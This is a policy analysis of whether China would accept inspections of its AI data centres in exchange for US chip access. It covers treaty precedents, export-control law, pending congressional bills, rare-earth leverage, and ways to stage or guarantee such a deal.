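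The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. This resembles the leverage view's idea of offering chip access in return for inspections, except that the same restrictions apply to every country outside the treaty. It is hard to know how much the restrictions influenced China, which had other reasons to join, including wanting Japan to remove the chemical weapons it had abandoned there during the Second World War.

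Chemical weapons were an easier case than AI chips because China was renouncing them and most inspections took place at commercial plants. No member has ever requested a special inspection, so nobody knows how China would respond to a demand for sudden access to a suspected military site.

China was more cautious in the talks that produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It agreed to host eleven monitoring stations and a laboratory for a worldwide network. But it objected to letting countries use evidence from their own satellites and spies to justify an on-site inspection, because the United States had far better intelligence than China did. It also wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council. The final text requires 30 votes and allows evidence from national intelligence, within limits set by international law.

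China signed the treaty but, like the United States, has not ratified it. The treaty has never entered into force, so China has not had to admit inspectors under it. China's position in the talks still shows where an AI agreement would be hard to negotiate. China might accept routine visits by an international body to sites it had declared, but Washington would also want to inspect suspected secret data centres, often on evidence from satellites and spies.

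### What is lost if Chinese-made chips stay out

An agreement that covered only imported chips would keep inspectors away from Huawei's suppliers, but it would leave chips made in China unchecked. Even a Chinese output of just under 500,000 H200-class chips a year would supply nine projects of 50,000 chips each. Companies would also have a reason to move their most sensitive work to Chinese chips to avoid inspection. Chip denial would widen the gap by leaving fewer imported chips to inspect.

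Leaving some chips out of inspections would also weaken the checks on the chips that were covered. Suppose a data centre had 10,000 Nvidia chips and 10,000 from Huawei, and only the Nvidia chips were inspected. Even if honest records let inspectors account for every hour of work on those chips, the company could train a forbidden model on the Huawei chips without the inspectors seeing it.

The United States could recover some of this information without entering any buildings. Coe and Vaynman note that talks to freeze nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made missiles easier to count. A cluster of 50,000 Nvidia H100s needs roughly 70 megawatts of electricity, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment. Chinese chips generally need more power for the same work. Satellites could spot the cooling systems and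 substations of a site that large, but could not show whether it was training an AI model or running an ordinary cloud service.

The two governments could therefore agree to declare every data centre above a certain power limit and keep the chip factories closed to inspectors. Each could use satellites to look for undeclared sites and ask for restricted inspections of the declared ones. But a developer able to train a model across several smaller sites could keep each one below the limit, and the governments could tell how many chips were missing only by counting them from the factory onward.

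## Whether China could believe a promise of access

If China let inspectors see its data centres, it could not take back what they learned, even if the United States stopped supplying chips the following month. China's answer to any offer therefore depends heavily on *p*, its estimate of the chance that it would get the promised chips and keep getting them.

Even a modest annual risk adds up. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance each year that Washington will cut off the supply. The chance that the supply lasts three years is then 0.8³, or about 51%, and the chance that it lasts four years is 41%. In the earlier example of checks on imported chips alone, China would accept only if *p* was above 50%, so it would barely accept a deal that needed three years of supply to be worthwhile and would refuse one that needed four.

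### Who can lift the controls, and who can restore them

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad power over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and BIS exercises most of it. BIS can ease or tighten a chip control by issuing a rule. The act exempts such rules from the usual duty to consult the public first and from most court challenges. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote access took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards.

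BIS can sometimes stop chip sales without issuing a rule. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by writing to Nvidia, and three months later it had still not issued a rule, as Rhodium Group points out. It can also suspend or revoke any export licence without notice.

The president and others acting for him can direct BIS. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the trade talks with China, so promises to Beijing about chips would come from the department that had just helped to restrict them.

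That rule also contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about the legal status of existing data centres that serve Chinese companies. If Washington can revise its view of what was legal last year, a Chinese buyer cannot be sure that a purchase it makes today will stay legal.

Congress can overrule both BIS and the president by passing a law. Such a law could guarantee China access, but Congress has usually written restrictions, which tend to outlast their original purpose. A 1974 law denied normal trade relations to communist countries that restricted emigration. The American government found Russia fully compliant in 1994, but Congress kept the law in place for Russia until 2012, and the act that lifted it also imposed new human-rights sanctions.

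China has had a similar experience with satellites, which the United States had offered it in return for promises about missiles. In 1998, after allegations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress classified commercial satellites as military goods. In 2013 Congress let the president relax that rule, but the same law banned satellite exports to China.

A treaty, the most formal promise the United States could make, would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, far more than either party holds. A later Congress could still override it in American law with an ordinary statute. An executive agreement would need no vote, but the next president could abandon it, as Trump did with the Iran deal. Trump leaves office in January 2029, perhaps before inspectors could finish a first count of China's chips.

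### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress was about to reduce the president's freedom to offer China chips. The annual defence bill was expected to include the Chip Security Act, which covers location checks, and two measures on what China can buy, whose terms Faisal sets out.

If the AI Overwatch Act became law in December, its ban on Blackwell sales would last until at least mid-2028. Huawei's published plans show it matching the H200 around then, so the US government could not offer its best chips for most of the period when China needs them most. The act would also give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips.

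The 30-day review may not block many licences. Congress has a similar power over arms sales and has never stopped one with a resolution of disapproval, because the president can veto the resolution. If the chip review works the same way, a determined president could usually get licences through. But each large delivery to China would bring a month of public argument in Washington.

The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls on chipmaking tools with American ones. It covers machines from Japan's Tokyo Electron as well as ASML's. Beijing may want tools most, so this bill could damage a future bargain more than a ban on Blackwell chips would.

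A year earlier, the president could still protect his discretion over chip sales. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and lawmakers dropped it from the 2025 defence bill. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Jensen Huang of now claiming to support the Act after fighting it. Marketplace suggested that Trump might have to bargain with Congress.

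Congress may also legislate on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tang reports that the House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access. BIS has already restricted remote access by rule, but a later president could not repeal a statute without Congress.

The Congress elected in November 2026, with Democrats controlling both houses, is unlikely to be more generous about chip access. Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, held a news conference to pressure Trump during Xi's September visit, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren backs all three measures in the defence package. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that many Republicans have also signalled support for tighter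 controls.

The new Congress could extend the Blackwell ban, hold hearings on each large licence or add conditions to H200 sales. It could also pass a law that allowed more sales in return for inspections, which would be a more durable promise than any Trump could make alone. None of the three measures in the defence package includes such an exchange.

### What the reversals taught Beijing

Beijing could conclude from what happened in 2025 and 2026 that American chip controls are negotiable, or that the US could withdraw any concession it makes. Events in the autumn of 2025 support both conclusions.

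In September 2025, American and Chinese negotiators in Madrid agreed on a framework for TikTok's future. Bessent said China had received "the promise of things that won't happen", according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a discussion among China specialists that month. Two weeks after the talks, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The two governments never published what Washington had promised in Madrid, so outsiders can't tell whether the new rule broke that promise, though it must have looked that way in Beijing.

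China announced sweeping controls on rare earths ten days later. By the end of October, Trump and Xi had met in South Korea and agreed to suspend both those controls and the American rule for a year. Rhodium Group had earlier listed a draft of the rule among the measures meant to contain China rather than to bargain with it, but a few months later Washington was using the rule to bargain.

The H20 ban was an earlier example. In July 2025, officials said for the first time that they had always intended the ban, imposed in April, as a bargaining chip. Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested that Washington had allowed sales again in return for rare-earth magnets. Rhodium notes that this contradicted Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had told the Senate that there would be no such trade. A Chinese official trying to estimate *p* would have had conflicting accounts from two cabinet members.

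Enforcement seemed negotiable too. Tang reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce Department replied by listing the steps it had taken since opening its investigation in 2024.

Beijing appears to have responded by relying on Trump personally. "Trump is Xi's best option," the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She thinks officials in Beijing blame the latest restrictions on divisions within Trump's administration. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). That is reassuring for the next two years, but it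 doesn't help with a verification agreement that has to last for ten.

The short-term evidence better supports the view that controls are negotiable. Within months, China won the return of the H20 and the suspension of the ownership rule, and access to the H200 followed. The view that no concession is safe fits the longer trend, since BIS has kept expanding the controls since 2022 despite several retreats. A government that held both views would take whatever chips were on offer, avoid depending on them and give up nothing permanent in return. Beijing has done something close to this with the H200.

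### A price on each sale

The revenue shares made access look even less like a security arrangement. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, including Nvidia's H20. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Nvidia's chief executive had negotiated it down. Trump set the share for the H200 at 25%.

Taking 15% of the H20's price did not reduce any threat the chip posed to American security, so a sceptic in Beijing could conclude that security had never been the real reason for the restriction. China was also not a party to these bargains, which Washington made with Nvidia in return for money. Washington might instead have negotiated with Beijing and asked for a wider inventory of chips.

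The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share of H200 sales as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China. Researchers at Fudan University said this detour had increased fears of tampering. An offer to drop the share could remove one reason for the detour and might cost Washington little.

A government that earns money from sales has a reason to let them continue. If the share applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026, it would have raised about $600 million. But this is too small a part of the federal budget to protect the sales from a hostile Congress, and it did not stop the AI Overwatch Act from advancing.

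### Rare earths as a way round inspections

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026) describes two sets of Chinese export controls on them. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium. The October 2025 controls added five more elements and covered products made abroad with Chinese materials, much as American controls cover foreign-made chips. China has suspended only the October controls, until 10 January 2027.

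These controls weaken the leverage view. Beijing has no reason to open a data centre to inspectors if it can get relief from US chip controls by approving export licences. If Lutnick was right about the H20, Beijing regained access to that chip by supplying magnets it had been selling freely a few months earlier. One contributor to the ChinaFile discussion thought fear of losing Chinese export licences was also making Washington reluctant to expand its chip controls.

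However, minerals have won China only limited relief. They have not brought it Blackwell chips or advanced chipmaking tools, and they did not prevent the November 2026 rule. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released that rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The Shenzhen summit that followed produced no new agreement on rare earths or technology. A week after its warning, the ministry extended until 27 January a separate suspension of curbs on exporting minerals such as gallium and germanium to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

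Beijing may be saving its leverage for the January deadlines. It also has reason to cut off mineral supplies sparingly, because each cut-off encourages other countries to build their own mines and refineries, just as each American restriction encourages Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

### Rare earths as a guarantee

The same controls could make an inspection agreement safer for China to sign. Suppose Washington would gain *G* by cutting off chips after its inspectors learned what they wanted, and a mineral cut-off would do the United States harm equal to *M*. If *r* is Washington's estimate of the chance that China would retaliate, Washington would expect to do better by keeping its promise when *rM* is greater than *G*. If *G* were 5 and *M* were 20, *r* would have to be more than 25%. China's restraint in November 2026 may have lowered that estimate.

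Few of the countries that accepted inspectors under sanctions could have punished a broken promise this way. If Beijing is confident it can retaliate, it needs less trust in American politicians, and a change of president matters less.

But minerals would also protect China if it broke the agreement. Beijing could take delivery of the chips, expel the inspectors and threaten to stop magnet exports if the United States responded. American negotiators would probably want protection against this, such as a stockpile of magnets, and building one would reduce *M*. China also wants to use its minerals in disputes over tariffs and Taiwan, so it may be unwilling to commit them to a deal over chips.

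### Making the exchange safer

Negotiators could split the exchange into small steps, so that neither side risked much at any one time. For example, Washington might deliver a million H200s in ten batches of 100,000, and China might admit inspectors to another tenth of its data centres after each batch. If Washington stopped after four batches, China would still have 60% of its data centres closed to inspectors. Nobody could take back the 400,000 chips already delivered, enough for eight projects of 50,000 chips each.

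Staging works less well for chip factories, because the first visit may reveal most of a factory's secrets. China would therefore want to leave factories until last, when it would have most of the chips and the least reason to continue with the deal. Washington could keep some influence by promising newer chips as the old ones aged, but only if Congress allowed it. Under the AI Overwatch Act, each batch could also require another 30-day review.

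With escrow, a third country would hold the chips and release them when inspectors certified that China had done its part. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong show that large numbers of chips can be held between the seller and the user, but American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a neutral custodian would have to be somewhere else. Escrow would protect China from factory or shipping delays and let Beijing see that the chips existed.

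Storing the chips with a custodian would give China less protection against Washington. American export controls apply to the chips wherever they are, so BIS could forbid the custodian to release them. China could reduce that risk by insisting on storage in its own territory under a joint lock, but China could then break the lock. The chips would also lose value in storage as Huawei's own chips improved.

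Allied suppliers could also sign the agreement. The Netherlands and Japan make chipmaking machines and South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, so their promises could cover the goods that China finds hardest to replace. Their signatures would make it more embarrassing for Washington to withdraw, but wouldn't give China a dependable alternative source. Those governments could in principle keep supplying China after a US withdrawal, but BIS claims jurisdiction over many foreign machines made with American technology, and the MATCH Act would press allies even harder to follow American policy.

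Automatic penalties would spare China a long argument after a broken promise. The agreement could let Beijing suspend inspections the day BIS cut off a certified buyer. It could also give China a deposit that Washington had placed with a neutral bank. The two sides would still have to agree on who decides whether a breach occurred, since Washington could say that a new restriction was an ordinary response to smuggling. An international tribunal could settle such a dispute, but the United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals court in 2019 by blocking the appointment of judges.

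The United States cannot recall chips once they are sold. Engineers could solve this by designing chips that stop working unless the seller renews a digital licence. But such chips would lower *p*, and so would renting China computing power. Beijing has already accused Nvidia of hiding a similar mechanism in the H20.

A law requiring BIS to license a fixed number of chips each quarter, for as long as an agreed inspectorate certified China's compliance, would raise *p* more than any of these. Officials could restrict the chips only by showing that China had failed an inspection or by asking Congress to change the law. But opponents of the deal could try to repeal the law each December through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.
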